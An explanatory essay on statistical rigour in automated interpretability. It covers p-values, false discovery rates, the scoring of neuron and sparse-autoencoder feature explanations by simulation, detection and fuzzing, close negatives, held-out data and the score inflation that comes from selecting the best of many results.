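# Multiple Testing and False Discovery Control for Automated Interpretability Claims

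## Automated explanations and the problem of testing thousands of them

Automated interpretability uses language models to write short descriptions of what the internal parts of a neural network do. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, which varies with the text. To find out what a neuron does, a person can collect the passages on which its activation is high and look for what they share. People can do this for a few dozen neurons but not for hundreds of thousands, so in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to do it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with a written explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

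Neurons are awkward things to explain, because most of them activate in several unrelated contexts. Many researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations in more readable parts. An SAE takes the list of activations h at one point in the model and approximates it as a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction learned by the SAE, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both a poor approximation and the use of many nonzero z's, so only a few directions are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs in which fewer than 60 directions, out of many thousands, are active at once. Below, "feature" means either a single neuron or an SAE direction. Google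 DeepMind (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two of its Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, and the public library Neuronpedia (2026) holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data.

To explain a model's features, researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature activates; Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. For each feature, they then pick passages on which it is active, mark the activating tokens, and give the marked passages to a language model, the explainer. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. If the passages for an invented feature, number 4217, contain phrases such as "sorry for the delay" and "we regret the error", the explainer might write "expressions of apology". A second model, the scorer, then uses the explanation to predict where the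 feature activates in other passages. The better the predictions match the real activations, the higher the score.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations for a million features this way costs $200. No one will read a million explanations carefully, so researchers have to rely on scores to decide which ones to believe, and an explanation can score high by luck.

### The vocabulary of testing

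Suppose the scorer sees 20 passages, ten of which activate feature 4217, and classifies 15 correctly. To test the explanation, we start with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that the claimed effect is absent. Here the null hypothesis is that "expressions of apology" does not help the scorer, so it is effectively guessing by coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Guessing by coin toss would classify 15 or more of the 20 passages correctly about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02.

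The p-value of 0.02 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading, which here would mean a 2% chance that the explanation is worthless, first among 25 common mistakes. The calculation also rests on other assumptions, including that nobody chose the result for presentation because it looked good. If a researcher tried five equally useless explanations for feature 4217 and reported only the best, a p-value of 0.02 or lower would occur about 10% of the time, assuming the five tests are independent.

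A small p-value can also accompany a negligible effect. Given 10,000 passages, a scorer that is right 52% of the time produces a p-value below 0.0001, but an explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 52% is almost uninformative. The remedy is to test against a null hypothesis that includes a minimum effect, for instance that accuracy is no higher than 70%.

A false positive occurs when a researcher accepts an explanation for which the null hypothesis is true, and a false negative occurs when a researcher fails to accept one for which it is false. Power is the probability of accepting a true explanation, so a test with 80% power misses a fifth of the true explanations. Power depends on effect size and the amount of data, which can be scarce even in a corpus of 10 million tokens. In one Gemma SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 30% of the features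 activated no more than 200 times over the whole sample, and 15% never activated.

When researchers run thousands of tests, the number of errors on the final list matters more than the error rate of each test. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) gives the standard definitions. Let V be the number of false claims researchers accept and S the number of true claims they accept.

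- The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1, that is, that the list contains any false claim at all.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V / (V + S), the share of the accepted list that is false. It counts as zero if the list is empty.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion.

Nobody can observe the FDP of a real list, because that would require knowing which claims are false. A statistical procedure can hold the average FDP, called the FDR, below a chosen level, but an individual list may still have a higher FDP than the average. When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER, because accepting any claim makes the FDP 1. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so controlling it usually leaves more power than controlling the FWER.

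Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended controlling the FDR for screening, such as testing many chemicals as candidate drugs, where a modest share of false leads is tolerable because a second round of tests will follow. They thought controlling the FWER was important where one error could spoil the conclusion, as when a doctor picks a single treatment from those that beat the standard one. A catalogue of feature explanations is usually a list of leads to test further, but an engineer who builds a safety monitor on one feature from it is in a position closer to the doctor's.

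### Ten thousand explanations

In a hypothetical catalogue of 10,000 explanations, 2,000 are true and 8,000 are false. Each test has a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, so 1,600 of the true explanations and 400 of the false ones pass. False explanations therefore make up 20% of the 2,000 accepted, four times the error rate that the 5% threshold might seem to imply. The FWER is practically 100%.

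The gap arises because the 5% applies to the false explanations, while a reader of the catalogue cares about the accepted ones. If π is the share of all explanations that are true, α the false positive rate and P the power, then the false share of the accepted list is approximately

α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + Pπ]

and it climbs quickly as π falls:

| True explanations among 10,000 | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | False share of the accepted list |
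|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 86% |

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, used the same arithmetic to criticise biomedical research and got the same 36% and 86% when 10% and 1% of effects are real. He was writing about how to interpret one test at a time, and Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that "false-positive rate" might have been a less confusing name for his quantity. Low power also raises the proportion of false discoveries. If the tests in the first example had 20% power, they would pass only 400 of the 2,000 true explanations, and half the accepted list would be false.

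Nobody knows π for a real catalogue. There is some reason to think it was low for the first one, since OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that a little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring 0.8 or more. Explanations of SAE features score considerably better than those of neurons, but a higher average score does not measure how many explanations are true.

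### Three claims about one feature

So far "true" has meant that an explanation describes when a feature activates. Researchers also use explanations to support two other claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing. For feature 4217 the three might be:

- *It activates on apologies.* The null hypothesis is that passages containing an apology are no more likely to activate the feature than other passages.
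- *It predicts a label*, for instance whether a company's email answers a complaint. The null hypothesis is that the feature's activation is unrelated to the label.
- *It causes a behaviour*, namely that the model writes apologies. The null hypothesis is that removing the feature's contribution (an operation known as ablation) leaves the probability of an apology unchanged.

Evidence against one of these null hypotheses may not be evidence against the others. The feature might respond to apologies of every kind but be useless for sorting emails if this company apologises to everybody. Or it might sort the emails very well because it activates on order numbers, in which case the label claim is true but the explanation is wrong.

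In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) take the claim about activation to mean that a neuron activates on every input that refers to the concept and on no others. If the concept is apologies, the claim is false if the neuron misses some apologies or activates on other things. They separately test the claim that the neuron is a causal link between the concept and the output.

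The number of features causes the most trouble for the label claim, because one set of labels can be used to test every feature in an SAE. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the example of a researcher who looks for sentiment features among 32,000 candidates. Even if none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would pass a test at the 5% level.

An explanation can describe when a neuron activates without identifying its effect on the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter or keeping count of sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well either way. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although no simple description of the inputs fits it.

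*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which features' association with an answer was a poor guide to their causal effect on it. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features by their association with the answer had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit to the model's activations was only a quarter as large. The example was chosen after the fact as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such reversals are. All 39 features had passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple testing, but that procedure only limits false claims of association and doesn't test whether a feature affects the answer.

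The example follows from a general argument. Let F(x) be the model's output when its activations are x. Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations they produce. Now add to F a term ζ·(x − x₁), where x₁ is one of the observed activations and ζ is perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. This term is zero at every observed activation, so every correlation and p-value computed from those data stays the same. Yet if an ablation moves the activations in a direction in which ordinary prompts never vary them, its effect can differ between the two functions by any amount. Guo and colleagues conclude that observational scores do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. Anyone with access to the model can resolve this by computing its gradients or carrying out the ablation, but no number of passages and labels will substitute for doing so.

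A causal claim about a feature can mean more than one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes a feature that can steer a model's sentiment from one that the model itself uses to determine sentiment. Amplifying feature 4217 might fill the output with apologies even if the model normally uses some other mechanism to determine when to apologise.

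### The dead salmon

Brain imaging faced a similar problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cells, or voxels, and tests each for activity related to a task. In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that, at a common threshold of p < 0.001 per voxel, the scan showed one cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so roughly 130 should pass that threshold by chance if the data are pure noise. No active voxels remained when the researchers controlled the FDR or the FWER at 0.05, or even at 0.25. These corrections were already standard in imaging software,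 but Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant 2008 studies in *NeuroImage*, a leading journal, had reported results without them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, applies the lesson to neural networks, where several popular methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its central proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited sample of a network's behaviour, which should come with a measure of uncertainty and a test against a stated alternative. "Chance" is too vague an alternative because researchers can compare the real network with one whose weights are random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy, and each comparison tests something different. The paper also recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or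 mechanistic, which would prevent much of the shifting from one kind of claim to another about feature 4217.

Correcting for multiple tests probably will not be enough, as a small example shows. A network copies its input X to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing B leaves the output unchanged, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour. By the same test, B alone explains it, and so do A and B together. All three explanations fit perfectly, more data will not separate them, and choosing the simplest still leaves a tie between A and B. Researchers need a different kind of test, such as setting A or B to a chosen value and observing what happens. Written explanations have a similar problem. For feature 4217, "expressions of apology" and "polite phrases in business letters" may fit the same passages equally well until somebody tests the feature on an apology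 between friends.

Many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and cross-validation, were statistical remedies that researchers adopted case by case. The paper makes this point in response to the possible objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. This seems right as far as it goes, but the paper shows more convincingly that the problem exists than that solving it requires the full formal framework, which the paper itself treats as optional. The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and much of a public catalogue of explanations is exploratory in this sense. Researchers need an error rate if they cite the label on feature 4217 as a finding about the model, but not if they only use it to decide where to look next.

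## How an explanation is scored by simulation, detection and fuzzing

An explanation of a feature needs a score before anyone can attach an error rate to it. All the common scores compare the explanation with the feature's real behaviour on a sample of text, but the scorer's task differs from one to another, so they reveal different mistakes. An explanation can do very well on one score and no better than chance on another.

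### Simulation

In OpenAI's 2023 method, a language model uses only a neuron's explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI obtained the explanations. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and selected the five excerpts with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and generated a short explanation.

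A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then receives the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. For each token it predicts an activation from 0 to 10. The prediction need not be a whole number, because the program takes the probability that the simulator assigns to each value from 0 to 10 and computes the weighted average. The score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real activations:

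r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σ(sₜ − s̄)² × Σ(aₜ − ā)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over the tokens of all the test excerpts together, so each explanation gets a single correlation, not an average of several. A score of 1 means the simulated activations are an exact rescaling of the real ones. Useless predictions score about 0, and scores can be negative.

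The test set normally consists of five excerpts on which the feature activates strongly and five random ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this mixture to score SAE features because ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens, and most features activate so rarely that ten random excerpts would probably include no strong activation. They would prefer to use only random excerpts if the sample were large enough. With the small sample, random excerpts alone gave much lower scores, as OpenAI had also found for neurons.

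Suppose a feature activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and the explanation is "the word 'stop'". The test set has one strongly activating excerpt and one random excerpt, each four words long, with one token per word.

| Token | We | don't | stop | here | They | won't | quit | trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
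| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the simulated ones average 1. Subtracting these averages, multiplying the two differences at each token and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 56 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 64. The squared differences add up to 88 for the real activations and 56 for the simulated ones, so the score is 64 / √(88 × 56), or about 0.91.

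That score is very high for an explanation that wrongly predicts activation on every "bus stop". Replacing the random excerpt with "The bus stop closed" lowers the score to 0.62, because the simulator predicts 8 for "stop" but the feature doesn't activate on any of these words. The correlation therefore reflects the mistake only if the test set contains "stop" in a sense that doesn't activate the feature.

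OpenAI scored the 6,400 neurons in each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers this way. Only about one neuron in 300 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI takes to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on its top-activating text. The highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Typical scores are far lower. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an average of 0.147 for layer 10, and Lee and colleagues got about 0.12 for neurons drawn evenly from all the layers, using GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Scores also fall as the explained model gets larger. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

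OpenAI used the correlation partly because a more direct test took too much compute. In that test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones as the model runs and measure how much its output changes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change from replacing the activations with their average. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score.

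### Too broad and too narrow

The "stop" example comes from a real neuron. According to the credits of the 2023 paper, Leo Gao of OpenAI discovered the "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that explanations were overly broad. The research group EleutherAI, which developed detection and fuzzing, uses a feature of this kind to describe two opposite errors. It treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. Two quantities then describe its quality:

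- Precision is the share of the passages picked out by the explanation that really activate the feature.
- Recall is the share of the activating passages that the explanation picks out.

The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with perfect recall but poor precision. Changing it to "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" makes precision perfect, but the explanation is then too narrow because it misses every "won't stop".

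Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall. Half of the test excerpts are chosen because the feature activates strongly on them, so an explanation that misses those activations scores much lower. An explanation that is too broad scores lower only if one of the few random excerpts contains text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

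Measuring precision properly would require simulating much more text, which is extremely expensive with a model like GPT-4. Gao and colleagues therefore used a cruder kind of explanation, a set of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can check against text without a language model. This let them measure both precision and recall. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. But token patterns cannot express an idea like "expressions of apology", so measuring precision remains expensive for explanations in English.

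Researchers can also test whether a score changes when an explanation is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) adds randomly chosen inputs to a concept and checks whether the score changes. Using real broader categories instead, such as "animals" for a neuron that activates only on dogs, gave essentially the same results.

### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activations is between zero and nonzero values. Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should be judged mainly on whether it lets a scorer tell activating passages from the rest. In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five passages in random order, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature. Half did not activate the feature and half did, with ten of the activating passages from each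 tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths.

The detection score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. As a check, Paulo and colleagues scored randomly assigned explanations, which had a median of 0.51. The proper explanations had a median of about 0.75, and a quarter of them scored below roughly 0.65. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, using detection to test 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs about $590, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper version of simulation and $18,700 for the version that works with any commercial model.

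A scorer can do well at detection without knowing which word in a passage activates the feature. If a feature activates on the word "goal" in football reports, the explanation "football reports" would be good enough. Fuzzing tests whether the scorer can also use the explanation to identify the activating tokens. The scorer receives the explanation and passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the activating tokens. EleutherAI's original version uses 70 passages per feature, all of which activate it. Fifty have marks on the activating tokens, and 20 have marks on other tokens chosen at random.

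A scorer that approved every passage would be right 71% of the time on this set. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correctly and wrongly marked passages, for which chance is 0.5. This mattered because the scorer was failing to recognise the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer and found this worrying because the wrong marks were random. A scorer might also spot wrongly marked passages without using the explanation, because random marks look odd.

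This kind of fuzzing cannot show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation of the "stop" feature. The correct marks are all on "stop" and the wrong ones are nearly all on other words, so a scorer using this explanation is right almost every time. The narrow explanation loses points because it leads the scorer to reject correctly marked "won't stop" passages.

Comparing an explanation's scores on different tests can reveal what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues describe one explanation, about verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the marked words were indeed linking verbs such as "is". It scored only 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because such verbs appear in many kinds of passages and the explanation is too vague about which ones count. Another explanation, about web addresses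 containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Marked web addresses were easy to recognise, but the simulator couldn't predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 explanations, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The human ratings are weaker support than they may seem, because the raters judged how well an explanation fitted individual passages. "The word 'stop'" would presumably satisfy them on every passage that activates the feature.

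Neither detection nor fuzzing accounts for how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds a test in which the scorer ranks three examples from strongest to weakest activation. An uninformed scorer would get the exact order right one time in six. The paper also defines an explanation's contribution as its score minus the score of an uninformative prediction. Comparing scores across methods requires some adjustment of this kind because 0.6 is far above chance for simulation, where chance is 0, but only slightly above chance for detection.

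### Scoring by similarity, by rating and by writing new text

Embedding scoring is cheaper still, at about $50 for 100,000 features. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Paulo and colleagues embed the explanation and the test passages, then rank the passages by similarity to the explanation. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

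Embedding scoring captures the subject of a passage better than its wording. One feature activated on words like "plus", and its explanation mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator located the right tokens, and the explanation scored 0.73 in simulation. Its embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation" does not resemble a description of conjunctions. Our two faulty explanations of the "stop" feature would probably get similar embedding scores, since they are so similar in meaning.

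A related method, surprisal scoring, measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a passage when given the explanation instead of the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of other passages. The score is again an AUROC with a chance level of 0.5, but its correlation with simulation scores was only 0.15.

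The scores so far start from the explanation and try to predict the activations. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, also work in the other direction. A language model rates passages from ordinary text according to how clearly they express the explanation's concept: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. After discarding the passages rated 1, Puri and colleagues rank the rest by the feature's activation and calculate what they call purity:

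purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At each activation threshold j, pⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that are above it. Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations all occur on concept passages. An irrelevant explanation scores roughly the proportion of concept passages in the sample, not 0.5, so purity scores from samples with different proportions are not directly comparable.

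Precision means something different in this formula because the classifier is now the feature, not the explanation. An explanation that is too narrow lowers purity. Under "'stop' after 'don't'", the "won't stop" passages activate the feature strongly but do not count as expressing the concept. An explanation that is too broad may still have high purity. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the explanation "belt", and its purity was high.

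Puri and colleagues also examined explanations of Llama 3.1 8B neurons from an explainer that its developers had trained to score well on simulation. Many of the explanations had high simulation scores but low purity, and the top 10% by simulation score had worse purity than the sample as a whole. One plausible reason is that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An explanation may score well on simulation by describing the few strongest activations, but miss much of what activates the neuron more weakly.

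A different test did catch the "belt" error. Puri and colleagues measure what they call clarity by having a language model write new passages from the explanation and checking whether these activate the feature more strongly than random passages do. A chance score is about 0. A model given only the word "belt" will write about trousers and conveyor belts, and those passages don't activate the feature. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would fail in the same way. The narrow explanation would pass easily, though, because every "don't stop" the model wrote would activate the feature, and the model would have no reason to try "won't stop". When EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each explanation, a significant fraction of explanations had no passages that activated the feature. The writing model may have caused some of these failures.

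*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses a pass-or-fail version with five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not. An explanation passes if the average activation is strictly higher on the first five. A worthless explanation would probably pass well under 50% of the time, because SAE features are inactive on most text, so both averages will usually be zero, and a tie counts as a fail.

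Intervention scoring concerns what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation altered. A scorer reads both continuations, and the score is the average of

log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)

which should be about 0 if the explanation has nothing to do with the change. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions that alter the model's predictions by the same amount. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which suggests that some features with poor explanations of their inputs have a simple effect on the output. Intervention scoring can't decide between the two faulty "stop" explanations, however, because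 both are about when the feature activates.

### Choosing the non-activating passages

Many of these scores don't penalize explanations for being too broad, usually because of the test passages. Suppose that in every 10,000 passages of ordinary text, one contains "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and 20 contain it in other contexts. "The word 'stop'" matches all 21, so its precision is below 5%. But if a researcher draws 100 non-activating passages at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains "stop", in which case the explanation gets a perfect detection score.

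The alternative is to use close negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. Imagine a detection test with ten activating passages, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten non-activating ones. The random negatives never mention "stop", whereas the close negatives all contain it in other contexts. A scorer that applied each explanation literally would get these results:

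| Explanation | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |

With random negatives, the broad explanation scores the same as the correct one and higher than the narrow one. A researcher who chose the highest-scoring explanation would therefore have no reason to prefer the correct one to the broad one.

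In 2024, EleutherAI tested explanations on close negatives, which were the top-activating passages of the ten features whose SAE directions were most similar to that of the feature being explained. Balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80% to roughly chance, and rose again as EleutherAI used less similar features. This suggests that most of the explanations identified the general area in which a feature activates but not what distinguishes it from its neighbours. The drop probably exaggerates the problem, because similar features often activate on the same passages. EleutherAI did not remove these overlaps from the negatives, so the scoring counted some correct answers as errors.

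Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, made close negatives central to their method. They select non-activating sentences by similarity, aiming to disprove explanations more often than random sentences would. This stricter test exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore that a feature may respond to several different things.

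Ma and colleagues also changed how explanations are written. They divide each one into components instead of using a single free-form phrase, and their explainer refines it by searching through a tree of possible revisions. Both changes improved the explanations. So part of the excessive breadth seems to come from how explainers work, rather than from the inherent difficulty of describing a complicated feature in a few words.

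Close negatives test a different claim from random negatives, rather than measuring the same one more accurately. With random negatives, the label "expressions of apology" for feature 4217 has to separate apologies from football reports and computer code. A high score is evidence that the feature is related to apologies, or perhaps to polite letters in general. Showing that it responds to apologies in particular requires negatives such as thank-you notes and letters of condolence.

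The results also depend on how closely the negatives resemble the activating examples, and there is no standard for this. Random negatives remain common. *DECODE* (2026) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) both use them for detection, and the latter found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports detection scores for both random and similar negatives. For each feature, it uses 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 on which a similar feature is active but the tested one is not, which avoids the overlap in EleutherAI's experiment. The gap between the two scores roughly indicates how much of an explanation's score comes from getting the general subject right.

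## Held-out data and the stability of scores

Whichever test researchers use, the score comes from a sample of passages, and another sample would have given a different score. These sampling errors mostly cancel out when researchers average many scores, but not when they test an explanation on the passages that inspired it or keep only the highest of many scores.

### Four uses of the same text

Researchers use text to train the SAE, to give the explainer examples to work from, to choose among rival explanations or features, and to run the final test. Held-out data are examples that nobody has used to write or choose the explanation being tested.

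Overlap between the SAE's training text and the final test text is probably the least harmful kind. An SAE may learn directions that suit its training text better than other text, which would make its features look cleaner there, but it trains on so much text that the difference is often small. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* trained three SAEs on the language model Apertus-8B. Two of them approximated the model's activations as accurately on new text as on the training text. The third, a Matryoshka SAE, had an error about 25% larger on new text.

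Writing and scoring an explanation on the same passages is a more serious problem. Suppose feature 4217 responds to apologies in general, but eight of the ten passages the explainer sees happen to be apologies from airlines. The explainer might write "apologies for flight delays", which fits most other apologies badly, and a test on the same ten passages would not reveal the mistake. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives GPT-4o a feature's top-activating passages and asks for both a description and an interpretability score in a single prompt. Human annotators checked GPT-4o's judgements, but agreement about those passages is not evidence that the description holds for new ones.

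Splitting the passages at random may not be enough, because web text contains many copies. If a corpus contains 40 copies of a company's standard apology, a random split will almost certainly put some on each side, so the explainer will already have seen part of the test. The problem is especially serious for top-activating passages, because identical passages produce identical activations, so copies rank together and can fill the top ten. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing near-duplicates first and then assigning whole documents, or whole websites, to one side of the split.

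Holding out data cannot remove what a language model memorized in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six published analyses of how models carry out particular tasks. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but it may have recalled or guessed some of the published answers.

### The best of many scores

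Suppose 1,000 features have equally good explanations, each with a true score of 0.5, meaning the average it would get over an unlimited supply of test passages. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly that of a detection score from 25 passages. The expected value of the highest of n scores is then

0.5 + 0.1 × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 features, mₙ is about 3.24, so we should expect the best score to be near 0.82. The winner is no better than the other 999. If we test it again on fresh passages, its expected score is 0.5, because the new error has nothing to do with the error that made it win.

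The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a researcher writes ten explanations of one feature and keeps the one that scores best. For ten draws mₙ is 1.54, so ten explanations that each have a true score of 0.5 have an expected best score of 0.65. Rescoring the chosen explanation on fresh passages again brings its expected score back to 0.5. If the researcher repeats this selection for all 1,000 features, the published catalogue will have an average score of about 0.65 and a best score of about 0.89, though every explanation in it has a true score of 0.5.

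Testing on more passages reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. With 200 passages per feature, a detection score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.035, and the best of 1,000 worthless explanations would still score 0.61 on average.

This kind of selection is easy to find in published work. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) picks the ten features with the highest automated scores from each of several SAE designs, then compares those same scores. The top design scored 0.887, yet the explanation of one of its ten features combined legal terminology, prostaglandins and sociodemographic factors. Lee and colleagues focused on neurons with high simulation scores and took the scores to mean that the neurons' existing descriptions were highly accurate. They then judged new descriptions against the existing ones, although some of the high scores were presumably due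 to luck.

### Agents that revise their explanations

Agents have made selection harder to see because it now happens inside the tool. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which starts with an ordinary explanation, writes inputs that should and should not activate the feature, and runs them through the model. It then revises the explanation based on the failures. By default it runs three rounds with 24 test inputs each, and it stops early if accuracy reaches 80% and a language model's confidence in the explanation reaches 85%.

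Testing on new inputs in every round doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still stops at the first good result. An explanation with a true accuracy of 70% has about an 11% chance of scoring at least 80% on 24 inputs. If three rounds of revision leave its true accuracy unchanged, the chance of at least one such score is about 30%.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the benefit of revision by ranking each feature's original explanation against up to four revised ones, using seven measures. A revised explanation came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five explanations were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time, so the Gemini and Claude results are about what chance would produce. With GPT-4o mini, the original did better than a typical revision. Some revisions probably helped. For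 example, one feature's original explanation, about technology and troubleshooting, left out that the feature responded to informal French. A fairer test would choose one revision per feature and compare it with the original on new inputs, where each would have a 50% chance of ranking higher if they were equally good.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did use a separate test. Its agent also writes sentences, measures the feature's activations and revises its explanations, but the simulation score comes from passages that the explainer has not seen. Across 12 combinations of model and layer, with ten features in each, the average simulation score was 0.64 for Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.71 for the agent's. The average share of newly written sentences that strongly activate the feature rose much more, from 0.30 to 0.59, and this measure closely resembles the feedback that the agent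 works with. The larger gain may be real, but an agent can also achieve it by narrowing its explanations, which simulation on varied passages would be more likely to penalise.

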